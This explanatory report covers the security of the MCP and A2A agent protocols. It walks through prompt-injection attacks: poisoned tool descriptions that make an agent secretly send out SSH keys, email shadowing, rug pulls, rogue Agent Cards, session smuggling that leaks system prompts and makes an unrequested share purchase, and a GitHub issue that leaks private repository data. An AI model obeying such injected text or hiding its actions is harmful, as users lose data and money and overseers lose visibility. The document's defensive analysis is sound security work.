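# Do AI agent protocols such as MCP and A2A create unacceptable security risks?

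## How MCP and A2A work, and how a hostile server can steer an agent

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) are open standards for connecting AI agents to other software. An agent is a language model run in a loop. It can call a tool to search a database, send an email, or run a command, then use the result to decide what to do next. MCP connects an agent to its tools and data. A2A connects one agent to another, often one that a different company built and runs. The AI company Anthropic released MCP in November 2024, and Google launched A2A in April 2025.

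MCP and A2A spare developers from writing custom code for every connection between an AI application and a tool, or between two agents sharing a job. MCP spread fast. Anthropic, in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*, counted more than 10,000 active public servers in December 2025. By July 2026 the main developer kits were drawing close to half a billion downloads a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), though one developer or one automated build can account for many downloads. Use of A2A is harder to gauge. The project claims over 150 supporting organisations in A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), but a company can support a standard without using it. Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, put the number of AI firms using it at 5 out of 22.

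Security researchers published attacks on MCP within five months of its release. The maintainers of MCP and A2A, and the large companies behind the protocols, argue that better specifications and tighter limits on agents can contain the risk. Critics answer that an agent should not have broad access if a stranger can redirect it with a paragraph of text.

### One MCP request from start to finish

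MCP connects a client to a server. The client is the part of an AI application, such as a chat program or a code editor, that connects to tools, and the server is the program that offers them. The server may run on a remote machine, or the client may start it on the user's own computer using the STDIO transport, which is the subject of a separate security dispute.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification in force since July 2026, uses a weather lookup as its running example. The client first requests the list of tools. The server replies with an entry for each tool, containing its name, a short description of what it does, and a schema of the inputs it takes, in this case a city name or zip code. The application puts these entries into the same context as the user's question. The context is all the text the model processes before it produces its next words.

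Suppose the user asks whether to take a coat in New York. The model outputs a request for the weather tool with "New York" as the location. The model can't contact the server directly, so the client sends the call. The server runs its code and returns the text "72°F, partly cloudy". The client adds that text to the context, and the model then either answers the user or requests another tool.

Text written by the server's operator therefore reaches the model through both tool descriptions and results. Error messages are another route, because the specification advises clients to pass them to the model so that it can correct its inputs and retry. Descriptions deserve the most attention because they arrive before the model has chosen a tool and can remain in the context even if the model never calls the tools they describe.

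The July 2026 revision removed the opening handshake and the session, so each request now stands alone. A server that has to remember something, such as a shopping basket, returns an identifier, and the model passes it back on the next call. A server can also answer a call by asking for more input, such as a username, and the client retries with the answer attached. Clients can store the tool list for a period the server sets (five minutes in the weather example). These changes make servers easier to run at scale, but the server's operator still decides everything the server sends.

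Ideally, a person reviews the model's choice of tool before the call goes out. The first version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), already advised applications to show which tools the model can use and to ask the user for confirmation. The current version also advises clients to display a tool's inputs before the call, so that the user can spot data being sent out accidentally or maliciously. All of this advice uses the word "should", which in technical standards marks a recommendation that developers can depart from for good reason, whereas "must" marks a requirement.

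### Delegating a task over A2A

With A2A, the client and the remote system are both agents. *A2A v1.0*, a developer's guide (Ghumare, 2026), describes the remote agent as opaque, meaning the client cannot see its tools, memory, model or plan.

Contact between A2A agents starts with the Agent Card, a file that an agent publishes at a fixed path on its domain, stating its name, skills, address and login requirements. The card describes skills through names, tags and sample requests in ordinary language. The second part of *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) lists this among the protocol's gaps because the standard doesn't define what a skill means. Either a model reads the cards to match a job to an agent, or the developer writes a routing table by hand.

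Say a planning agent needs a driving route to San Francisco airport that avoids tolls. It reads a mapping company's card and sends the request as a message. The remote agent opens a task with an identifier and a state. The task may finish at once, but a longer one can run for twenty minutes or stop halfway in a state that means the remote agent needs more input or a login. Once the client replies, work resumes, and the remote agent returns the output as an "artifact". During the task, the remote agent may well call MCP servers of its own, and the client can't see those calls.

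An MCP tool call is usually one request and one result, but a delegated task can become a conversation in which a remote model bases each message on the delegating agent's last reply.

### Who governs the protocols

Neither MCP nor A2A still belongs to the company that started it. On 9 December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, the non-profit that looks after the Linux kernel and much other shared software. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the fund. At launch, its top tier of members included these three companies and Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google and Microsoft (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025).

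Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation in June 2025, and IBM merged a rival protocol into it that August. The first stable version followed in March 2026. On 17 August 2026, A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes the move as protection against any single vendor's control. The foundation's membership had reached 305 organisations by 22 October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

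Under the terms that Model Context Protocol (2025) published when it joined the foundation, each project keeps control of its own technical direction, and the governing board handles budgets, member recruitment and approval of new projects. MCP's maintainers, not the foundation, would therefore have to write any stricter rule for MCP clients, and each product's maker would have to make its own approval box clearer. Several of these makers are top-tier members of the foundation.

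### Why a model follows text that it should only read

Prompt injection means placing instructions in text that a model reads, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview, and the model does so instead of assessing the CV.

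The December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, is mainly a warning to security staff who think they have met this problem before. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form. Programmers stop it with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the visitor's entry so that the database never runs the entry as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from a single run of text. David C concludes that there may never be a fix as complete as the one for SQL injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can get it to use its privileges on the outsider's behalf.

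Developers label the text in a model's context to separate the developer's instructions, the user's words, the model's own reasoning and the output of tools. Models are meant to treat tool output as information that carries no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of these labels internally. They trained classifiers to detect, from a model's internal activity, which label a passage carried, using the same passages under every label so that only the label differed. Then they took a conversation about gardening and labelled all of it as user text, including the model's own reasoning. The wording outweighed the label, and the classifiers still scored the reasoning passages as reasoning, at 85% on average, against 2% for user text.

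Measured confusion also predicted how agents behaved. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate was 2% among the attempts with the least confusion and 70% among those with the most. This is a correlation, but Ye and colleagues also ran a causal test, using attacks that forge a passage of the model's reasoning. When they reworded the forgeries to remove the model's characteristic style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

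The models in these tests date from 2025. When a web page contained a plain injected command to upload a secret file, all but one of them complied in 2% of trials or fewer. Adding forged reasoning to the same command raised the figure to between 56% and 70%. So a model can often tell a tool's output from its user's instructions, but not reliably when an attacker has worked on the phrasing.

Malicious instructions are harder to guard against in a tool description than in a web page. A web page is supposed to provide only information, but a model needs direction from a tool's description to know when to use the tool and what to supply. An honest description might direct the model to look up a customer number before calling the tool, and a hostile one can use the same sort of sentence to direct it to look up a password.

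### Invariant Labs' experiments on Cursor

Invariant Labs, a small security company, demonstrated this on 1 April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025), by Luca Beurer-Kellner and Marc Fischer, introduced the term "tool poisoning" for prompt injection in a tool description and reported two experiments on Cursor, a popular AI code editor that works as an MCP client.

For the first, Invariant built a server with a single tool that added two numbers and also took a free-text note as input. In the tool's description, Invariant instructed the model to read two files on the user's computer before doing the sum and to put their contents in the note, on the pretext that the tool would fail otherwise. One was Cursor's MCP configuration file, which typically holds the credentials for the user's other servers. The other was an SSH private key, which can be used to log in to other machines. Invariant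 also instructed the model not to mention the files and to fill its answer with an explanation of how addition works.

Cursor's agent did as the passage asked. It read the files and sent them to the server as part of the sum.

Cursor asked the user to approve the call before sending it, but this didn't prevent the attack. The dialog showed a simplified tool name and hid most of the inputs, and even its expanded view didn't show the key. As far as the user could tell, they were approving an addition. A client built this way follows the advice to ask for confirmation but defeats its purpose, because the user can't see what they are approving. It also falls short of the current advice to display inputs.

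The second experiment used two servers. One was trustworthy and offered a tool for sending email. The other was Invariant's and again offered a bogus adding tool, but this time the hidden passage was about the email tool. It instructed the model to send every message to the attacker's address, supposedly for technical reasons, and to name the real recipient in the body. It also claimed that the application would otherwise crash and lose data, and instructed the model not to mention the change of address to the user. When the user then asked Cursor to send an email, the agent sent it to the attacker, even when the user had specified the recipient.

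In this attack, called shadowing, one server's description changes how the agent uses another server's tools. Connecting to the malicious server is enough, even if the user never runs the bogus calculator, because the description enters the same context as everything else. The agent did not mention the switch, and the false address appeared only in the inputs of the email call, where Cursor's users were least likely to see it.

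Even if a user inspects a server before approving it, the server can later change its tools or their descriptions, an attack the notification calls a rug pull. Invariant compared it to a known problem with Python's public package index, where an author can publish a harmless package and later replace it with a harmful version. MCP's design makes the change easy, because clients fetch tool descriptions from the server and the list of tools can change over time. Under the current specification, the server can notify the client when the list changes, and the client then requests the new one. The specified message flow has no step in which the user approves the new text. Invariant noted that a rug pull combined with shadowing could take over an agent while only trusted tools appeared in the log.

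Invariant Labs proposed three fixes:

- Clients should show users the full tool descriptions, and mark which parts the model can see.
- Clients should pin the version of each server and its tools, comparing a hash (a short fingerprint of the text) so that any later change shows up.
- Clients should put stricter boundaries between servers and control what data passes from one to another.

Pinning would catch a rug pull, but it doesn't protect against a description that was already hostile when it was approved, or against hostile tool results, which are new text on every call. Displaying descriptions helps to the extent that users read them. Boundaries between servers address shadowing most directly, and Invariant's example of a tool for this was its own product. Invariant sold security software for agents, and it ended the notification by urging readers to adopt extensive safeguards of the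 type it offered.

That interest is a reason to look closely at the experiments. Invariant wrote the hostile servers itself and didn't report how many trials it ran or how many failed. It said Anthropic, OpenAI and the automation service Zapier were susceptible too, but it described experiments only on Cursor. It identified no victims. It did print the code of the poisoned tools, so anyone with a copy of Cursor could check the result. The notification is good evidence that the attack worked on a widely used product in April 2025, but it doesn't show how often anyone was attempting it.

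### The same attacks between agents

In A2A, the Agent Card takes the place of the tool description and has the same weakness. Ghumare distinguishes two attacks. An attacker can copy a trusted agent's card and change only the address, so that the work goes to the attacker, or can poison a card by putting instructions for the client's model in its descriptions and sample requests. Security writers often call the first attack "shadowing" too, but Invariant uses the term for an attack that gives the model instructions about someone else's tool. Signed cards, which A2A version 1.0 supports, let a client detect a forged or altered card, but they don't protect against malicious instructions written by the card's rightful owner.

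Even a crudely poisoned agent card can steer a host agent. In LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle*, a security consultant set up a host with four agents to choose from, including a currency converter and a rogue. The rogue's card described it as able to do everything well and included an instruction always to pick it. When asked for the value of one pound in dollars, the host's model reasoned that the currency converter was the most appropriate choice, but then chose the rogue. The test was a single question on a mock-up in which the four agents gave scripted replies, so it illustrates the weakness but doesn't show how often such an attack would work.

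In October 2025, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gave a fuller demonstration using a technique it named "agent session smuggling". The attack uses the conversation that follows the card, so the card itself doesn't need to be poisoned.

Unit 42 built a financial assistant, which served a user and could trade shares, and a malicious remote research assistant. The user asked the financial assistant for a portfolio summary and then for a briefing on AI market news. The financial assistant delegated the briefing over A2A. The research assistant first asked a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions. In answering them, the financial assistant revealed its system instructions, a list of its tools with their input formats, and the entire history of its session with the user. The research assistant then delivered the requested briefing.

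In a second run, the research assistant used the extra turns to give instructions, and the financial assistant bought 10 shares that nobody had asked for. This version assumes that the attacker already knows what tools the victim has, which the first attack would reveal. The researchers could see the smuggled exchanges because they were using a developer's interface that shows every internal step. An ordinary chat window would probably have shown the user only a news summary.

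Unit 42 argued that MCP does not allow this sort of attack, because MCP servers generally keep no history between calls and have no model behind them. That is true of the typical server, but these limits hinder a determined attacker less, since an MCP server can also respond to a call with further questions, and its operator can run a model behind any tool.

Unit 42 said its research reveals no vulnerability in A2A itself. The attack exploits agents' default trust in their partners, and Unit 42 believes it would affect any protocol that remembers earlier turns. LevelBlue's consultant was also reluctant to blame A2A for the agent card that exaggerated its agent's abilities. Invariant, however, had announced a "critical vulnerability" in MCP when a model followed instructions in a server's text. The mechanism is much the same in all three cases, so whether each author blames the protocol depends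 on how far they expect it to protect a model from the content it delivers.

Unit 42 had not seen session smuggling in the wild, but it judged the attack realistic because an adversary only needs to get a victim agent to connect. Like Invariant, Unit 42 had products to sell, and it listed them beside its advice. But its first recommendation was that software should pause before any sensitive action and ask the user through a channel the model cannot write to, such as a notification on the user's phone. This costs little and also addresses the failure in Cursor's dialog.

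## The case for hardening the protocols through successive revisions

MCP's maintainers accept that models follow instructions they find in content, and don't claim that the protocol fixes this. They argue that ordinary software around the model can limit what a misled agent does, through login checks, network rules and sandboxes (environments that restrict what a program can reach). The protocol mostly contributes authorisation, the rules on who may use which server.

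A common standard such as MCP has an advantage over custom code because its maintainers can correct a rule once, and developers receive the correction when they update their developer kits. Companies that wrote their own connections would each have to find and repair their own login flaws. The TypeScript, Python, Go and C# kits all supported the July 2026 revision on the day of its release, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

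The maintainers also dispute how much of the danger comes from MCP. In a March 2026 blog post on tool annotations, they pointed out that a single injected instruction can make an agent with unrestricted command-line access leak data, whether or not MCP supplied that access. They conceded that MCP makes dangerous combinations of tools easier to assemble, because users routinely mix tools from several servers in one session.

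### What a label on a tool can do

A tool annotation is a label that a server attaches to a tool to describe its behaviour. Since March 2025, MCP has had four annotations that bear on risk. They indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether the tool interacts with the outside world. A client might skip the confirmation box for a tool that only reads and show a warning before running one that deletes files. If a tool has no annotations, clients are supposed to assume the riskier answer for each of the four.

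The server writes its own labels, so a hostile one can mark a tool as read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a label knowing that it might be false. The maintainers decided to call every label a hint and require clients to distrust hints from servers they have no other reason to trust. According to the post, anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool can't send data out should get it from network controls or a sandbox.

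Labels could be more useful in combination. Once a tool has brought in outside text, a client could treat the session as tainted and block any action that might send data out, or ask the user first. This defense wouldn't depend on the model noticing an attack, though it would depend on accurate labels. Five proposals for new labels or related features were open in March 2026, including one that GitHub and OpenAI wrote together after running into gaps in their own products.

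The labels were little used in practice. Many servers came without them, and most clients trusted any server once it was installed. No client displayed the labels in its approval prompts. The closest equivalent in production was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of its users had switched on.

### Separating the server from the token issuer

MCP uses OAuth for authorisation, the web standard that lets a user give an application limited access without sharing a password. An authorisation server, called the issuer below, logs the user in and issues an access token. The application sends the token with each request, and the service that holds the data checks it.

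In early 2025, MCP's rules in effect made each MCP server its own issuer, because clients looked for the issuer's details at the MCP server's address. Aaron Parecki, who edits OAuth standards and works for the login company Okta, set out the problem on 3 April in *Let's fix OAuth in MCP* (Parecki, 2025). He wanted each MCP server to have a dedicated issuer, but objected to requiring the same program to do both jobs, since OAuth had long allowed developers to buy or borrow the issuer. His model was PayPal, whose MCP server had its own token addresses but sent users to the ordinary PayPal page to log in.

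Solo.io, which develops gateways for MCP traffic, raised a more basic objection in its article *MCP Authorization is a Non-Starter for Enterprise*. It argued that companies already have a central login service and don't let back-end systems issue tokens.

Under the June 2025 revision, an MCP server now only checks tokens, and a client must name the server it wants a token for (Auth0, 2025). *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) illustrates the resulting steps with the example of an assistant fetching a board presentation from a company file store.

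The assistant first requests the presentation without a token. The file store rejects the request and points to a small file that identifies its trusted issuer. The assistant then opens the issuer's page in the user's browser, requesting a token for use at the file store's address. After the user logs in and approves, the issuer returns a token that records the file store as its "audience". The assistant repeats its request with the token attached, and the file store sends the presentation.

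Suppose an attacker breaks into the file store, copies the token and presents it to the company's payroll server, which trusts the same issuer. The token is genuine and hasn't expired, but the payroll server rejects the request because the token's audience is the file store's address. Without an audience, the payroll server would have had no way to tell that the token was meant for another server.

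Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires this check and forbids a server from passing the client's token to other systems behind it. If the file store uses a separate search service, it has to get its own token for that service.

However, audience binding works only if the issuer supports it, and Solo.io's *Enterprise Challenges With MCP Adoption* (2025) found that most login providers didn't yet implement the standard for it, though some had workarounds. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) also makes authorisation optional. Local servers on the STDIO transport should not use this scheme, but take their credentials from the computer they run on.

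### Identifying clients that nobody has met before

OAuth normally expects developers to register an application with the issuer in advance. That doesn't work when any MCP client may connect to any MCP server, so MCP at first recommended dynamic registration, in which a client registers itself when it connects. Parecki warned that this leaves no record of who built the client. Solo.io reported that companies refuse anonymous registration because they can't easily monitor the clients or revoke their access.

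Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes an attack that exploits dynamic registration. Some MCP servers are go-betweens for another company's service, and use the same fixed ID with that service for every client. When a user approves access, the service stores a cookie in the user's browser to remember the approval. The attacker registers a malicious client with the go-between, giving the attacker's site as the return address, and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the service finds the cookie and skips its approval page. The go-between then sends a login code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and can act as the user.

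No language model takes part in this attack, so a fixed rule can stop it. The rule requires the go-between to show its own approval page for each new client before contacting the other service. The maintainers' case is strongest here because they can fix the flaw by changing a sequence of steps.

The November 2025 revision introduced a replacement for dynamic registration, the client ID metadata document. The client's ID is now a web address that its maker controls, where the issuer can read a description of the client. This connects the client to a domain name but doesn't show that the client is honest, and the issuer still has to decide whether to accept it. The document alone also can't stop one program on a user's computer from impersonating another that uses a local return address.

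Parecki (2025) was equally pleased with the revision's other large change, enterprise-managed authorisation, in which a company's login service decides which MCP servers its staff can use. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* describes how an administrator approves a connection to Claude once, and employees receive it at their first login according to their groups and roles. Parecki's employer, Okta, was the first login service supported, so it had a commercial interest in the scheme. The scheme gives companies the central control that Solo.io wanted, but it also removes a point where an employee might have asked whether the agent needed the access.

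### The July 2026 revision

An ordinary web issuer serves many applications, whereas a single MCP client may deal with a dozen issuers, some of which it discovered only minutes earlier, as Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* (2026) explains. An attacker who runs one of these issuers can try a mix-up attack, which tricks the client into sending the attacker a login code that an honest issuer produced.

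The July 2026 revision counters mix-up attacks by having the issuer include its name in the response. The client records the expected name before opening the browser and discards the response if the names differ. Clients must make this check when a name is present, but issuers only "should" supply one. If an issuer neither sends a name nor advertises that it does, the client proceeds without the check. Dissanayaka, an ambassador for the foundation that hosts MCP, wrote that the change "slams the door" on these attacks, but for now that is true only with issuers that send their names. The maintainers expect to make the name compulsory in a later revision.

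Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists related repairs. Clients must not reuse one issuer's credentials with another, and dynamic registration is now deprecated. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements to authorisation and finds that all apply established OAuth practice and none introduces a new concept. This is an advantage because companies already know how to operate these controls. However, the refinements address only the problems OAuth was built for, which do not include applications that a stranger's text can redirect.

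### When a misled agent holds a valid token

The July 2026 rules would not stop the attack in Invariant's email experiment, in which a hostile server got the agent to misdirect mail through a trustworthy one. The user would have logged in to the email server and approved the agent's access. The token would name the email server as its audience, come from the right issuer and cover sending mail. The email server would check all this correctly and still deliver the message to the attacker.

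The same goes for the bogus adding tool that collected a private key. The user chose to connect to that server, so any token the agent sends there was issued for that server, and the agent passes the stolen key as an input to a permitted call. Dissanayaka acknowledges that a valid grant "does not tell you the agent should have wanted it."

Authorisation can still reduce the harm. A token's scope lists what its holder may do, and the Model Context Protocol advises clients to request only what they need. An agent with permission only to read files can't delete them, even if it is tricked into trying, because the server would refuse the call and name the missing permission. The client can then ask the user to grant that permission, but the protection is lost if the user approves without looking closely.

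Scopes are also coarse. Tigera gives the example of a finance team's agent that may read the ledger but never transfer funds, and argues more broadly that companies need rules on particular tools, inputs and amounts, checked at every call. The token identifies only the application, so a server couldn't distinguish between two hundred agents running inside it. When one agent delegates to another, the last server in the chain receives a valid token from its immediate caller but no record of who started the work. Tigera sells software for these problems and doesn't want the protocol to solve them, but its description of the gap matches the maintainers' own.

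The Model Context Protocol's maintainers acknowledged in their August 2026 roadmap that authorisation "is built around a person approving access in a browser". More and more callers are agents running in the cloud, acting for a user who isn't present or handing narrower authority to sub-agents. The maintainers want to replace pasted keys and long-lived tokens with a standard way for servers to recognise these agents. They also plan to introduce tokens that a client can use only by proving that it holds a matching key, which would make a stolen token much less useful. None of these changes would protect the email server in Invariant's experiment, because the agent that made the harmful request was authorised to use the server.

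The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, similarly distinguishes familiar security threats that AI and MCP amplify from new attacks in its guidance on MCP. It proposes defences for both, covering the supply chain of servers and tools as well as identity and access. Better authorisation rules mostly help with the familiar threats.

### How A2A signs an Agent Card

A2A's main protection against forged agents is the signed Agent Card. Version 0.3 had a place for signatures, and version 1.0 specified the signing method, which Ghumare describes. Two programs can write the same card with different spacing or field order, so the owner's software first converts the card to a standard form. It then signs that text with a private key and attaches the signature and where to find the matching public key. A client that downloads the card converts it the same way, fetches the public key and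 checks the signature. If someone changed the agent's address in the card after it was signed, the check fails.

A successful signature check shows that whoever holds the key signed this exact card, but not who that is. A fraudster can copy a card, change its address and sign the result with a new key, and a client that accepts any key it is pointed to will find the signature valid. Clients therefore need their own list of trusted organisations, and A2A provides no standard registry for building one.

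Version 1.0 also has rules for an agent that needs a login or a person's approval partway through a task. Pausing to ask doesn't itself give the agent permission, and a credential obtained during one pause doesn't automatically cover later messages. Credentials should travel outside the chain of agents, because otherwise every agent in the chain could read them. These limits are sensible, but the financial assistant in Unit 42's experiment already had the authority to buy shares, so it had no need to pause.

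### Whether the new design shifts the burden to developers

Shortly before the July 2026 revision was released, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri of the security company Akamai made a different criticism of it in *The New MCP Specification*. They credited the revision with removing some old weaknesses, including the session identifier that an attacker could steal to impersonate a user, but argued that it left developers to build protections that the protocol used to provide.

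Their main example is a job that pauses for an hour to wait for approval. The client resumes it by returning the identifier that now stands in for a session. If the identifiers are easy to guess and the server doesn't check who presents them, an attacker can take over someone else's job. Akamai's researchers raised similar worries about other features. A client can attach unsigned metadata describing itself as an administrator, and a server might accept it without verification. A developer who copies a tool's inputs into web headers to speed up routing can expose a password to every system that logs those headers.

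The maintainers' security guide addresses part of this. It forbids servers from treating possession of an identifier as proof of identity, and it recommends that they tie each identifier to the user named in the verified token. Only the second measure defeats a guessed identifier, and it isn't required. Akamai, which sells protection for MCP traffic, is right that developers now have to write this code themselves. It is less clear that users are worse off, since stolen session identifiers posed much the same danger before, and the researchers illustrated their attacks without reporting any real cases.

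Slow adoption is a more serious problem for the argument that a shared protocol can be repaired once for everyone. MCP's maintainers promise to keep deprecated features for at least twelve months, and dynamic registration still works for issuers that haven't switched to the newer method. This spares companies a sudden break but keeps older, weaker arrangements in use. A2A has a similar lag, as its JavaScript kit reached version 1.0 four months after the specification did.

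In *The Updated MCP Spec*, a Solo.io webinar, Posta and Sun (2026) welcomed the stateless design and the closer fit with OAuth, but said that clients, servers and gateways all needed substantial work to comply. Client registration, audience binding and the handling of credentials for other systems remained unresolved at many companies. Even Anthropic, which created MCP, was still rolling out support across its products on release day, according to its *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

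## The case against giving agents broad access while prompt injection persists

Because MCP's login rules can't stop a stranger's text from redirecting an agent, critics conclude that agents should have less access. Some would only keep certain tools apart, while others oppose a whole class of agent.

### The lethal trifecta

Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, set out the argument in two posts. He published *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025) about a week after Invariant Labs' experiments on Cursor, and *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) that June. Together they amount to four premises:

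1. A language model follows instructions in whatever text reaches it, and it can't reliably tell its user's instructions from anyone else's.
2. MCP encourages users to combine tools from different sources. Some of these tools read private data, some bring in text that outsiders can write, and some can send data out.
3. If one agent has all three abilities, an outsider can write text that directs it to fetch the private data and send it to them.
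4. No known safeguard prevents this every time.

Willison concludes that users should never let one agent combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and the ability to send data out, which he calls the lethal trifecta. Users can easily create this combination by accident. A tool that reads email provides both private data and untrusted text, since anyone can send the user a message. Almost any tool that makes a web request can send data out, even if it only loads an image.

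Willison doesn't blame the protocol. He wrote in April that the same danger arises whenever a model with tools reads untrusted text. One of Invariant's demonstrations had used a malicious MCP server to steal a user's WhatsApp history through a second, legitimate server. Willison pointed out that the attacker might not need the malicious server, because a WhatsApp message with the same instructions could be enough.

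The first premise has weakened since 2025, when Willison thought there was a "very good chance" that a model would obey a command planted in a web page. The best models now refuse most such commands, so the argument depends more on the fourth premise. Vendors often advertise that their filters catch 95% of attacks, but attackers can look for the other 5%, and Willison calls 95% a failing grade in web security.

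The trifecta also covers only data theft. In Unit 42's experiment, the purchase of shares the user had not ordered did not require any way to send data out. Willison's April post warns more broadly against mixing untrusted text with any tool that can act for the user, which does cover that purchase.

### How an honest server exposed private repositories

GitHub, where many developers store their code, offers an official MCP server that has all three abilities by itself. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) showed how an outsider could misuse it.

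Invariant set up a demonstration account with several private repositories and a public one containing a simple Pacman game. Anyone can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public GitHub repository, and Invariant filed a malicious one. In the text, which Willison reproduces in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Invariant complained that the project's author deserved more recognition. It asked the reader to look through all the author's repositories, write a chapter about the author and list everything else they were working on, and added that the author did not care about privacy.

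The user then asked Claude 4 Opus, a very recent model at the time, to look at the open issues. The agent read the malicious issue, opened the private repositories, and wrote what it found into a pull request (a proposed change) on the public Pacman project, where anyone could read it. The leaked details included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

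Every tool in this attack worked as intended. Invariant announced a "critical vulnerability" in the integration but said that GitHub could not fix it by patching its server. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but Invariant noted that many choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

Invariant proposed a rule, enforced outside the model, that would limit an agent to one repository per session. The rule would have stopped the attack when the agent first tried to open a private repository, but it would also stop an agent from copying a fix from one project to another at a developer's request. GitHub took a narrower step that August. According to GitHub (2025), its server now scans tool calls involving public repositories for passwords, keys and other credentials. The scan protects against a serious kind of leak, but it wouldn't catch private information that doesn't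 look like a credential, such as a salary or a plan to emigrate.

### How far the critics would go

Willison's rule still allows quite powerful agents. An agent can read private files if it has no contact with the outside world, or browse the web if it has no access to anything private. In the April post, he said tool use was the next big feature he planned to add to his own software.

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, sounded more absolute in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025), writing that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks". He was responding to a demonstration in which a document shared through Google Drive contained instructions, hidden in tiny white type, that told ChatGPT to find the victim's access keys and send them out in an image URL. But he asked only that people "stop and really think" before deploying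 any agent.

Schneier's later essays with the computer scientist Barath Raghavan, both on Schneier on Security, explain why he expects no quick fix. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025) names MCP as a source of new weaknesses, because a model can check that a tool call has the right form but can't verify what the tool will do. The essay argues that a developer can have only two of fast, smart and secure. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* applies this tradeoff to a drive-through restaurant and suggests using an agent trained only to take food orders, which would pass everything else to a manager. So Schneier accepts some agents that strangers can talk to, provided the agents are narrow.

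Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, comes closer to calling for a halt. She objects to building agents into computer and phone operating systems, where they can read messages after the app has decrypted them. Fortune's *AI agents are an existential threat to secure messaging* (November 2025) quoted her as calling this integration "very reckless and insensitive to cybersecurity and privacy basics". The Next Web's *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* (2026) reported much the same position.

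Learning Library's *Velvet Glove Coup* transcribes Whittaker's talk to the Chaos Communication Congress, a hackers' conference. She demanded that operating system makers stop reckless deployment, keep agents out of every app whose developer has not opted in, and show users a readable log of what the agent does. She called these measures tourniquets and said they don't solve the underlying problem. In his part of the talk, her colleague Udbhav Tiwari used MCP as an example of how an agent with legitimate access can leak data. Whittaker's own criticism was aimed at the operating system, and most of it would not apply to an MCP client limited to a few chosen tools.

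*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face, ranks systems by how much control the user gives up and argues that the risks to people rise with each level. An agent at the top level can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. An agent one level below chooses which tools to use, when and how, from a set that people have fixed. Mitchell and colleagues oppose only the top level, and they think agents that keep some human control offer a better balance of benefits and risks.

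A typical MCP agent belongs on the lower level, so the conclusion doesn't rule it out. But the boundary is less firm than it looks, because a coding agent with an unrestricted command line can write and run any code, and an MCP server can change its list of tools after a person has approved it.

### What national cyber agencies advise

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has published advice similar to Willison's. In a post for the centre, David C tells developers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can. If a system can't tolerate the risk left after other precautions, it may be a poor use for a language model.

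He endorses a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Willison and another developer, Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's level. An agent reading email from strangers would lose access to any tool the user wouldn't give a stranger. In the GitHub case, the agent would have lost access to the private repositories as soon as it opened an issue written by an outsider.

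David C also warns against products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and against filters that block known phrases, since attackers can reword an instruction endlessly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, supports him. It tested twelve published defences with attacks tailored to each, and the attacks defeated most of the defences over 90% of the time.

On 1 May 2026 the British centre and agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand issued joint guidance. NCSC-NZ's *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services* lists six agencies as authors, including the US National Security Agency. According to the news summary *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance* (2026), they recommend never giving agents broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, and using them only for low-risk tasks. The law firm A&O Shearman's summary,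 *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, describes a gradual approach that starts with lower-risk tasks and leaves more room to expand later. On either account, governments are advising organisations to adopt agents cautiously rather than abandon them.

### Designing around a model that outsiders can fool

Some researchers agree with the critics that models will keep following injected text. But they argue that if ordinary software controls what a model can do after an injection, developers can keep more of an agent's usefulness than a ban on combining tools would allow. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats prompt injection as the first of seven stages in an attack. Later stages include gaining privileges and spreading to other systems, so defenders have further chances to intervene.

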